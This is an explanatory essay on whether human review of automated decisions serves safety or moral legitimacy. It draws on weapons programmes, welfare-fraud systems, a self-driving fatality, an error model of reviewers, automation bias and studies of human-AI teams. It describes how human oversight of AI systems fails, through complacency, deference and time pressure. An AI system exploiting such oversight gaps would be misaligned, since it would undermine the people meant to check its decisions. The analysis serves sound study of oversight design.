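# Is a human in the loop needed for safety, or for moral authority and public trust?

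## What "human in the loop" means and what the dispute is about

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision of an automated system before the system carries it out. Legislators, armed forces and companies promise such a person where software takes on decisions that can do serious harm, such as whom a weapon strikes, how long an offender stays in prison or who loses a state benefit. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty government policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms. They also find that the law typically does not specify why the human is there.

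One example is CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to let a group of drones work together under one operator. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) describes how a search-and-destroy mission would run. The operator draws a box around an area and tells the drones to search it. When their software classifies something as an enemy target, the drones send the classification to the operator for confirmation. The system then requests authorization to fire. A person therefore exerts control at three points, when drawing the box, confirming the target and accepting the plan of attack.

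If the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and the operator notices before confirming the strike, the operator saves the people on the bus. When the software is right and the operator agrees, confirming only delays the strike by a few seconds, but many people would still want the operator there. They might say that someone has to answer for a killing, that a machine should not decide to kill, or that the public would never accept such strikes without an operator. None of these reasons depends on the operator catching mistakes, so a record of caught mistakes would neither support nor refute them.

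### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, as at CODE's confirmation step, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises the individual decision. Crootof and colleagues give the example of hiring software that scans applications and video interviews and rejects candidates without any employee ever looking at them.

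People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, writes of a human "over" the loop where others say "on". Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including people whom others would place on it. American defence policy divides the categories differently again. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The 2012 wording, which Chesterman gives more fully, expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so "autonomous" there covers both a human on the loop and a human out of it. The main requirement of the policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not mention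 a loop. It asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying when that judgment must occur. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate the terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

A single system can also change arrangements during a mission. DARPA (2018) reports that in tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the CODE aircraft began under a supervising mission commander and then, when communications degraded or failed, pursued their objectives "without live human direction". Aegis, a naval weapon system that can track and engage more than a hundred targets at once, has four levels of autonomy. Davidovic explains that a commander can choose a different level for each type of threat, so the same ship may need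 a person's approval to engage one kind of target but not another.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. If the task is to move the car up and down, the human left the loop when elevator operators disappeared. If the task includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to go to, the passenger has always been in the loop. Similarly, the CODE operator who draws a box and then loses radio contact is out of the loop for each shot but has still made a decision about the mission.

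People can agree on the label and still know little about what the person can do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human on the loop, a safety driver named Rafaela Vasquez. Chesterman recounts that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. That function had been disabled to avoid erratic behaviour, and the system was not designed to alert Vasquez. Police concluded that Vasquez had most likely been watching a television programme.

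The same worry applies to CODE in a milder form. In its programme summary, *CODE*, DARPA explains that most unmanned aircraft need continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts, and that this severely limits the scale of operations. CODE is meant to let one operator command several aircraft, where previously each aircraft needed at least one operator (DARPA, 2019). An operator with six aircraft has less attention for each request than an operator with one, though both are "in the loop" when they approve it. The operator may also defer to the screen, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

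Crootof and colleagues say a person needs "power, information, judgment, and time" before others can fairly hold them responsible for the final decision. Their definition of a human in the loop requires none of these, because laws so often place people in systems without checking that they can do anything useful. Other writers reserve the term for people with real influence, or use "meaningful human control" to mark the difference. The choice of definition matters less than the fact that "a human approved it" can be true even when that person looked for only a second and could not have refused.

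### Two claims about what the person is for

The safety claim is that a system needs a human in the loop because outcomes would be worse without one. This is an empirical claim, at least once people agree which outcomes count. Researchers can test it by comparing how often the system errs with and without a human.

The legitimacy claim holds that the human is there mainly to supply moral authority and public trust, whatever the effect on outcomes. Moral authority here means the standing to make a decision for others, which is different from the ability to make it correctly. A parent may choose a child's school badly and still be entitled to choose. Error rates cannot settle this claim, but they can affect how much harm results from acting on it.

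Both sorts of reason can apply to the same decision. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud, and it accused people and began taking money from their wages without any human involvement. A later audit, reported by Crootof and colleagues, found that 93 percent of its determinations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human had reviewed the case. This is some evidence for the safety claim, though the comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and a reviewer who lets through that many false accusations is a weak safeguard. One could also think that, whatever the error rates, an official ought to stand behind the accusation when the state calls someone a fraud.

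In other cases, only one sort of reason applies. A pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends an aircraft into a nosedive is there for safety. If the autopilot could recover by itself, passengers would seem to have no grounds for complaint. In sentencing, the only reason for keeping a human may be moral. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge (they call this "an immense if"), dignity and proper justification might favour keeping the judge in a central role.

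Sometimes neither reason for a human in the loop applies. An incoming missile isn't owed a human decision about whether to shoot it down, and a defence that has to react faster than a human can may work worse if it waits for approval. But this depends on the object being a missile. Chesterman mentions incidents in which autonomous defences engaged friendly craft that came within their range. If the object might have a crew on board, both reasons apply again.

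### Nine roles, and which of them serve outcomes

The two claims are broad, and a person in the loop may do several more specific jobs at once. Crootof and colleagues describe nine such roles, in a list they call illustrative rather than complete. They note that not all of the roles aim at accuracy or efficiency. They do not sort the roles on that basis, but a reader could do so from their descriptions.

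| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it serve the outcome of the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system, or slow its adoption | Usually, where speed itself causes harm |
| Interface | Help users enter information and understand results | Partly; it may also just make results easier to accept |
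| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Mostly not, though reasons help people to contest errors |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Not directly |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Not directly, though the prospect of blame may induce care |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | No; the benefit goes to the worker |

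Several of these entries are debatable. For example, Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the dignitary role. In the strong version, a human presence is itself a mark of respect. In the weak version, the human makes the process less objectifying by doing things such as considering individual circumstances or hearing a challenge, which also tend to improve the decision. Someone who holds only the weak version should be satisfied by a machine that could do these things equally well.

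The roles require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who explains a result needs insight into how the machine reached it, but does not need to be able to change it. A person who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present. A rule that requires "human oversight" without stating its purpose is therefore risky, because a company could comply by employing someone to take the blame.

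The stated purpose of keeping a human in the loop is not always the real one. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch errors. Sometimes they are right. But a regulator concerned only with errors could also demand a more accurate algorithm, and that option tends to be overlooked when job protection is presented as a safety argument. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many humans in the loop today fill stand-in roles, but they give no count.

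Chesterman draws a coarser division, based on what troubles people about autonomous systems in three fields. Driverless cars raise practical problems, chiefly how to manage risk, which he links to utilitarian ethics, where actions are judged by their results. Autonomous weapons raise the moral problem of whether a machine should make certain decisions at all, however well it makes them, which falls under duty-based ethics. Algorithms used by public authorities raise problems of legitimacy, which belong to political theory, because a public body must justify its processes as well as its results.

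His practical problems correspond to the safety claim. His other two categories both fall under the legitimacy claim, so that claim contains more than one idea. On weapons, he cites a 2018 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross. As he reads it, the Committee wants humans involved in decisions to use force so that they grapple with the moral dilemma and take responsibility, not because it thinks humans are better at identifying other humans. When a tax office sends out penalties by computer, nobody's life is at stake, and the question is instead whether the law gave that power to an official.

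Chesterman's categories work better for sorting reasons than for sorting machines, because the fields do not match the problems as neatly as his scheme might suggest. His own example of Robo-debt, an Australian programme to recover welfare overpayments, concerns a public authority, yet much of what went wrong was inaccuracy. The software applied an incomplete version of complicated legal rules, and around one in five people received a debt notice in error.

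### Moral authority and public trust

"Moral authority" covers at least answerability, respect for the person affected and the right to decide. Someone is answerable for a decision if they can explain it and fairly be blamed if it was wrong. Respect concerns how the decision treats the person affected, for instance whether anyone considered them as an individual or only processed their data. The right to decide belongs to whoever holds the proper office or mandate, such as the judge in a trial, even if a bystander has better judgment.

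Respect, answerability and the right to decide can occur separately, even when every decider is human. A doctor who kindly and attentively delivers a diagnosis made by software, but cannot explain how it was made, shows the patient respect with little answerability. Chesterman's comparison with mercenaries isolates the right to decide. A hired soldier can hesitate over a killing and stand trial for it afterwards, yet many people object to private contractors holding that power. Chesterman argues that some functions are "inherently governmental", so a state may not transfer them to contractors, machines or anyone else. If he is right, putting a human in the loop does not by itself supply a right to decide, because the human must also be someone who may hold that power.

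Public trust differs in kind from all three. Perceived legitimacy means that people accept a decision as rightly made, whether or not it was. A survey can measure this acceptance but cannot establish that the decider had the standing to decide. Crootof and colleagues note that a human in the loop could make a decision appear more legitimate regardless of whether the reasons that person gives are accurate. They mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell a frustrated customer that the computer will not allow the request. Such a clerk might reassure people without having any authority. The public also sometimes rejects a decision that a properly appointed body reached by a fair process.

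This makes it awkward to group trust with moral authority in the legitimacy claim. Officials often value trust because people who trust a court or a clinic are more likely to cooperate with it, which is an argument about outcomes. Valuing trust for this reason also creates an incentive to make it look as if a human is responsible, which may be easier than making a human responsible.

### The equal-performance test

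Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, thinks it obvious that a human should confirm each target if the weapon works better that way. She then asks whether there is any moral reason to put a human in the loop when the system works "better or as well" without one. Her question helps to separate the two claims, and it can be generalized into an equal-performance test. To test a proposed reason for keeping the human, we suppose that the system would do at least as well alone and check whether the reason still holds. The operator's ability to catch mistakes would no longer be a reason to keep the human, but the need for someone to answer for a death might be.

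Davidovic is not persuaded that any such reason exists. She imagines an operator who targets a man because he is in known enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She compares this with an autonomous base defence system that fires on anyone who meets the same conditions, on equally good information. A person picks out the individual in the first case and approves a description that the individual fits in the second. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two, and thinks any difference must come from facts about which arrangement works better.

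The Red Cross position, as Chesterman describes it, supports the opposite view because it requires human agency and intention in decisions to use force. The disagreement is partly about whether approving a description counts as deciding about each person who later fits it. In Davidovic's example, somebody still defines the targets and the area. If her argument succeeds, it shows that the human need not be at the last step, but not that a system could do without human decisions altogether. She accepts that appropriate human judgment may come earlier, in development, testing or deployment.

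The test is a thought experiment, so it gives no reason to remove an operator from a real system that has not matched the operator's performance. Another limit is that "as well" can mean different things. For example, 1,000 objects might enter a defended area, 100 of them hostile. With an operator, the system might miss 20 hostile objects and fire on 2 harmless ones. Without one, it might miss 5 and fire on 17. Both arrangements make 22 mistakes, but the system alone fires on 15 more harmless objects. Crootof and colleagues point out that medical screening software that catches more cancers will typically also raise more false alarms, and that the two errors differ in seriousness. Choosing how to weigh the errors therefore partly determines what counts as equal performance.

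Rare events make equality hard to establish even when people agree on the measure. If the system alone committed a catastrophic error once in 100,000 engagements, a trial of 1,000 engagements would have about a 99 percent chance of showing none. Crootof and colleagues describe algorithms as brittle in unusual situations, and give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is harmless for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient should see that. A human kept for such cases would look redundant in nearly all the data. Humans also have rare lapses, which a short trial will miss too.

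The test also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an algorithm and a judge would give a defendant the same sentence, but being heard and judged by another person is part of being treated well. If outcomes include how the defendant is treated, the algorithm has performed worse than the judge. The dignitary reason for a human then becomes a safety reason, and the test can no longer distinguish the two. The solution is to count outcomes narrowly, as the errors, injuries, deaths and undeserved burdens that a decision produces, and to exclude how the decision is made. A defender of the human judge can then grant that the algorithm performs equally well and still object to it. Counting narrowly doesn't make that objection weaker or stronger, but the defender has to argue for it as a claim about respect rather than about error rates.

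## When a second look by a human reduces errors

If outcomes mean errors and the harm they cause, the argument for safety is that automated systems make errors and people catch some of them, so a system is safer when a person reviews its decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same software, DocBot, to develop treatment plans. The first hospital fully automates the plans. Suppose that at the second, a doctor reads each plan and can change it. Most patients would probably prefer the second hospital because they would think a second look can't hurt.

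A second look by a human can cause harm, because a doctor who can change a bad plan can also change a good one. It reduces harm overall only if the reviewer prevents more harm by correcting the system's errors than they cause by overturning its correct decisions. This depends on how often the system errs as well as on how good the reviewer is.

### A model of review

Let *e* be the system's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. After the review, wrong decisions come from two places. The reviewer misses some of the system's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). The reviewer also spoils some of the decisions that the system got right, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore:

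*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose DocBot writes 10,000 plans and a doctor reviews them, correcting 60% of the bad ones and spoiling 5% of the good ones. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.

| DocBot's error rate | Bad plans without review | Bad plans the doctor misses | Good plans the doctor spoils | Bad plans after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 850 (8.5%) |
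| 7.7% | about 770 | 308 | 462 | about 770 (7.7%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 495 | 535 (5.35%) |

The same doctor reduces errors in a system that errs 10% of the time, but increases them more than fivefold in a system that errs 1% of the time, because the better system leaves few errors to catch and many correct decisions to spoil. Review lowers the error rate only if *ed*, the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, the share in which the reviewer spoils a correct decision. This means the system's error rate, *e*, must be greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this doctor, that is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%.

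When the system errs only 1% of the time, a doctor who catches 60% of the errors reduces the total only if they spoil fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 good plans. Even a doctor who catches every error must spoil fewer than about 1 in 100. When most of a system's decisions are wrong, nearly any reviewer helps. If 93% are wrong, as with MIDAS's unreviewed fraud accusations in Michigan, a reviewer who corrects one error in ten lowers the error rate even if they overturn every correct decision.

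So far, every error has counted equally. Suppose that leaving a bad plan in place does 20 times as much harm as spoiling a good one. With the 1% system and no review, the 100 bad plans cause 2,000 units of harm. With review, the 40 that remain cause 800 and the 495 spoiled plans cause 495, for a total of 1,295. Review now reduces total harm, although it still leaves more than five times as many bad plans. It reduces harm whenever a missed error is more than 8.25 times as bad as a wrong override.

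Weighting missed errors heavily needs some justification. It is plausible when the reviewer's override only leads to another blood test. But if the reviewer replaces a good treatment with a useless one, the override may be as harmful as any error the system would have made.

The model leaves out the harm that delay can cause. It also counts an error as corrected only if the reviewer gets the right answer, whereas a real doctor might notice a bad plan and replace it with another bad one. Most importantly, it treats *d* and *f* as fixed features of the reviewer, when in practice they depend on the reviewer's caution, the working conditions and the system itself.

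### Skill at spotting errors and willingness to object

A reviewer can catch more errors by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates this from skill using signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint signal, here an error in the system's output, is present among noise. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they distinguish errors from correct output. Their response bias is how readily they report an error given the same apparent evidence.

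In the model, *d* is the rate of hits and *f* is the rate of false alarms. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of DocBot raises both, but one who becomes more sensitive, perhaps because the hospital gives them better information, can raise *d* without raising *f*.

The doctor in the 1% example may be too quick to object. Intervening only when nearly certain would stop them from doing damage, but at their level of skill they would still contribute almost nothing. The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence for an error follows a bell curve, with the same spread for good and bad plans. On that assumption, a doctor with the same sensitivity who spoiled only 1% of the good plans would catch about 33% of the bad ones. That would leave about 166 bad plans in 10,000, far fewer than 535 but still more than the 100 that DocBot produces alone. The best this doctor could do is catch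 about 7 of the 100 bad plans and spoil about 4 good ones, which would leave 97.

The original doctor looks better if missed errors are 20 times as bad. Catching 60% and spoiling 5% is then close to the best that someone with this sensitivity can do. So a hospital can't tell whether its doctors object too often until it decides how bad each kind of error is.

Software can also shift the point at which a reviewer objects. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), when a system recommends an answer, people mix their assessment of the recommendation with their assessment of the case, which changes how much evidence they consider sufficient. Systems that instead help people test a hypothesis leave that threshold about the same as it would be without assistance. Two designs could therefore produce the same overall accuracy but different mistakes. In the two online experiments of *Humans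 supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants checked information that software had extracted. What they were told beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

Unfairness is harder to fit into this framework than inaccuracy. A later biopsy can show that a cancer diagnosis was wrong, but no comparable test shows that a rejected loan application was unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. One reviewer might object whenever a bank approves fewer applicants from one group than from another, while a second might object only if two applicants with the same finances get different answers. They would disagree about which outputs were errors, so neither reviewer's *d* or *f* can be defined until the bank picks a standard. Researchers have also theorized about these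 judgments more than they have measured them. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) presents itself as a first step from speculating about sensitivity and bias in judgments of discrimination towards estimating them.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. People may use the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves, or they may keep looking but notice mainly what agrees with the machine. For instance, a judge who has seen a high risk score becomes more alert to the parts of the file that suggest the defendant is dangerous.

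*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down a passenger jet carrying 290 people in 1988. As Jones tells it, the ship's automated radar system initially identified the plane as an enemy, and none of the crew was willing to challenge it. The causes of the disaster are disputed, and one accident can't show how common such deference is, but it does show how much harm can follow when the people who could stop a system don't question it.

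Deference lowers *f* as well as *d*, because an overseer who rarely objects will also rarely object wrongly. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on joint decision-making by people and machines, reports that each mistake an overseer thinks they have seen, real or not, makes them more likely to reject the machine's next outputs. For example, a doctor who wrongly corrects DocBot on Monday may trust it less on Tuesday.

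Other causes have more to do with the job than with attitudes to machines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described them for operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her central observation is that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These tasks usually include watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

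Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 to show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens there. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, although someone then has to notice when the alarm system stops working.

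Taking over is difficult because skills fade. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced. They will also lack a current sense of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but someone responding to a sudden failure has no time to do this.

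Bainbridge also raises a more basic problem. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person checking it has no good way to know when to overrule it. She calls this "an impossible task". For example, when DocBot errs 1% of the time, the doctor changes 60 bad plans and 495 good ones, so only about 11% of the doctor's objections are right. To the doctor, the mistaken objections may feel the same as the correct ones.

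People can sometimes catch the mistakes of a machine that is better than they are at a task, because checking one feature of an answer can be much easier than producing the answer. A doctor who is no better than DocBot at planning treatment can still see that it has prescribed penicillin to a patient with a known allergy. People can also improve on what a machine that beats them would do alone. Jones describes a 2005 online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs won, ahead of several teams of grandmasters and a chess supercomputer called Hydra, because they were better at working with their computers. But they were actively playing, which is quite different from waiting for a machine to fail.

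Speed and case load limit what even a skilled reviewer can do. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that in extreme cases the option to override may disappear before the person can press the button. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was about how to design the job, so its results don't show how many errors the participants missed. *AI, Meet Human* concludes that overseers cannot monitor every prediction and need a way to choose which to check. The survey also finds that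 people are poor at judging their own ability to assess a machine, so they may choose badly.

Finally, the person may make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose DocBot and a doctor working alone would each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 1% of cases. If the same unusual symptoms misled both of them, both could be wrong in nearly 10%, and the doctor would approve almost all of DocBot's bad plans even without deferring to it. Shared errors are likely when a system has learned from past human decisions. *AI, Meet Human* reports that when a decision touches on stereotypes about vulnerable groups, overseers either avoid monitoring it or further confirm the stereotype. A biased reviewer therefore offers little protection against a system with the same bias.

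### Better systems, worse supervisors

Zerilli and co-authors (2019) call the difficulty of supervising automation "the control problem" and argue that it gets worse as systems get better. Operators stay alert when a system fails often, but after watching it work well for a long time, they start to assume it won't fail and stop checking. Zerilli and co-authors base this on decades of research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control. In terms of the model, *d* tends to fall as *e* falls.

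Making a system more accurate can then increase the number of wrong final decisions. Suppose a system errs 10% of the time and a wary reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If the reviewer never overrides a correct decision, 4% of final decisions are wrong. Engineers then halve the system's error rate to 5%. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, the final error rate is still 4%. If the reviewer catches only 10%, it rises to 4.5%.

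A reviewer who approves everything leaves the system's error rate unchanged, so a complacent review is no worse than none. The danger comes from relying on it. A hospital that would otherwise reject a system with a 5% error rate might accept it because it expects its doctors to catch most of the errors.

Zerilli and co-authors think that this danger peaks with systems that are mostly reliable but still need supervision. Once a system is almost perfectly reliable, as an automatic gearbox is, it no longer matters that nobody checks it. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend that organizations generally not reduce people to monitors unless the system makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. Otherwise, organizations could split the decision into parts and leave people to decide some of them. In special cases, they could also use a tool so clearly imperfect that nobody is tempted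 to defer to it.

Easier remedies don't seem to solve the problem. Zerilli and co-authors report that experts are as prone to complacency as novices and that training does little to prevent it. Adding a second reviewer may not help either, because people put in less effort when they share a task. Zerilli and co-authors are more hopeful about "catch trials", in which managers insert deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Both views could be right, since planted errors may raise *d* and *f* together, which managers could check by measuring *d* and *f*.

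Zerilli and co-authors describe a plan by New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, to split decisions between software and staff. The insurer handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Under the plan, software could approve a simple claim, such as one for stitches in a cut, but could not decline any claim. Whatever it did not approve would go to a member of staff. Staff would then spend their time on the difficult cases, where there are more errors to prevent, and no claimant would lose money because of an unchecked refusal. The software might pay some claims it shouldn't, but the insurer presumably minds that less than wrongly refusing a claim.

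The argument is strongest for people who watch a continuous process, because most of the research is about them. A judge who reads one file after another has a different task, but Zerilli and co-authors see no reason to expect less complacency there. They cite reports that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match a model's. These reports are weaker evidence than the studies of pilots and plant operators.

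### Faults that average error rates do not show

Defenders of human review make a good point in reply, that an average error rate describes a system's performance only under the conditions tested. People may matter most when the system faces untested conditions, malfunctions or is misused. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several such dangers. A model's accuracy can degrade over time, a problem called drift. Technical problems such as a power outage can make a system fail completely. Attackers can manipulate a system in ways that are hard to detect.

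Suppose DocBot writes 10,000 ordinary plans with a 1% error rate, and then a software fault affects another 100 plans, of which 60 are bad. Without any review, patients receive 160 bad plans. If the doctor from the earlier example reviews everything, the bad plans from the faulty period fall from 60 to 26, but those from the ordinary period rise from 100 to 535, for a total of 561. If the doctor reviews only the plans from the faulty period, the total is 126. A trial of DocBot that did not include the fault would measure only the harm the doctor does, and its results would suggest removing the doctor.

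In this example, having a doctor step in at the right time is better than constant review or no review. The benefit could be much larger than in the model, which treats each decision separately. If the doctor recognizes the fault after ten plans and switches DocBot off, that one correct judgment prevents all the later errors. A small chance of stopping a disaster may justify keeping a person in the loop even if that person does nothing useful for years.

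But the doctor has to recognize the fault, and this is where Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly. When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but long monitoring has left them with less. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it is too late. Training can't fully solve this because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but trainers can teach general strategies and let people practise solving problems with incomplete information. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, which could reduce the savings a company hopes to make by automating.

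So the reply justifies keeping a person who can take over only if the fault develops slowly enough for someone to respond, it shows signs that they can recognize, and the person has practised. Bainbridge says that failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Drift, by contrast, may be too gradual for a doctor to notice in any single plan, and someone who compares results across many patients has a better chance of finding it. A person at the controls offers little protection against misuse if they are the one misusing the system.

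The reply also supports having a human take over when the system fails, which isn't the job that "human in the loop" usually describes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this job from detecting errors in the system's outputs and from working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Taking over is the least demanding of the three, and a human on the loop could do it without approving each decision. Approving each decision might keep the person's skills fresh, but it also gives them thousands of chances to make a correct decision worse.

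### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A legislator who simply requires a human reviewer has no control over most of these factors. Jones examined five legal responses to automation, including rules on railway safety and automated phone calls, and argues that adding or removing a person without considering how people and machines work together tends to undermine the value the law was meant to protect. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

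The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button provides this for a factory robot, while someone overseeing university admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default.

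The second condition, epistemic access, means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and to know which action would reduce it, though their knowledge need not be perfect. Most of the problems described above affect this condition. Automation bias and exhaustion reduce what the overseer notices, time pressure prevents them from thinking the situation through, and an overseer who lacks expertise could not recognize some errors even with unlimited time.

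Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A drunk or severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it. So does someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars when the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. This definition is useful for understanding Bainbridge's findings on vigilance because it treats inattention as a flaw in the job, which telling the overseer to concentrate will not fix.

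The last condition is fitting intentions. An overseer must want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use their power, knowledge and self-control to reject well-qualified applicants of colour. A personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates may hesitate to correct an unfair ranking if that means interviewing people who look less suitable. Rules meant to encourage care can also discourage corrections. If overseers have to file a report when they override the system but not when they accept its output, they may let errors pass to avoid writing one.

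Sterz and colleagues add that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This connects the safety claim to part of the legitimacy claim, which is whether the person can fairly be held responsible for what happens.

The conditions are useful for explaining why a particular reviewer fails, but less useful for showing that a reviewer succeeds, because "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are deliberately vague and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The doctor in the 1% example can change any plan, knows medicine, is wide awake and wants to help, yet still makes the hospital's results worse. Sterz and colleagues could answer that someone whose objections are wrong 89% of the time does not know enough about when to object. That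 seems right, but we found the problem by looking at the error rates, not by checking the conditions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) instead judges oversight by its results, calling it effective if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The doctor's oversight would immediately fail this test, but a hospital couldn't use the test to decide what to change. The two approaches work best together. A hospital can use the four conditions to find improvements, then measure *d* and *f* to see whether they worked.

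Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between testing oversight with checklists, which are simple but may not work, and with experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course. But to find out how many errors the overseer catches and how many correct decisions they wrongly change, the inspector would have to give them cases with known answers, under normal time pressure and case load.

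## What trials and road records show about human supervision

When researchers test human supervision on cases with known answers, they have to choose what to compare it with. If doctors diagnose more patients correctly with software than without it, the software helps the doctors, but to learn whether the doctors help the software, researchers also have to test it alone. A hospital that can choose any arrangement needs to know whether doctor and software together do better than either would alone, because if they don't, it could do at least as well by relying on one of them.

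The claim that safety requires a human in the loop depends mainly on how a human and machine together compare with the machine alone. A trial can show that doctors do much better with the machine than without it and still not support that claim.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Over 95% of the systems had a human in the loop, who made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

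Hedges' *g* puts results from studies of hotel reviews and medical images on the same scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

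The average loss combines two opposite results. The combination of person and machine beat both when people alone outperformed the machine alone (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54).

One study in the collection shows both patterns with the same design. Participants saw a problem and the AI's prediction, and some also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of problem. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. With the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone. Participants must therefore have corrected at least 170 of the 270 mistakes the AI would make in 1,000 bird images.

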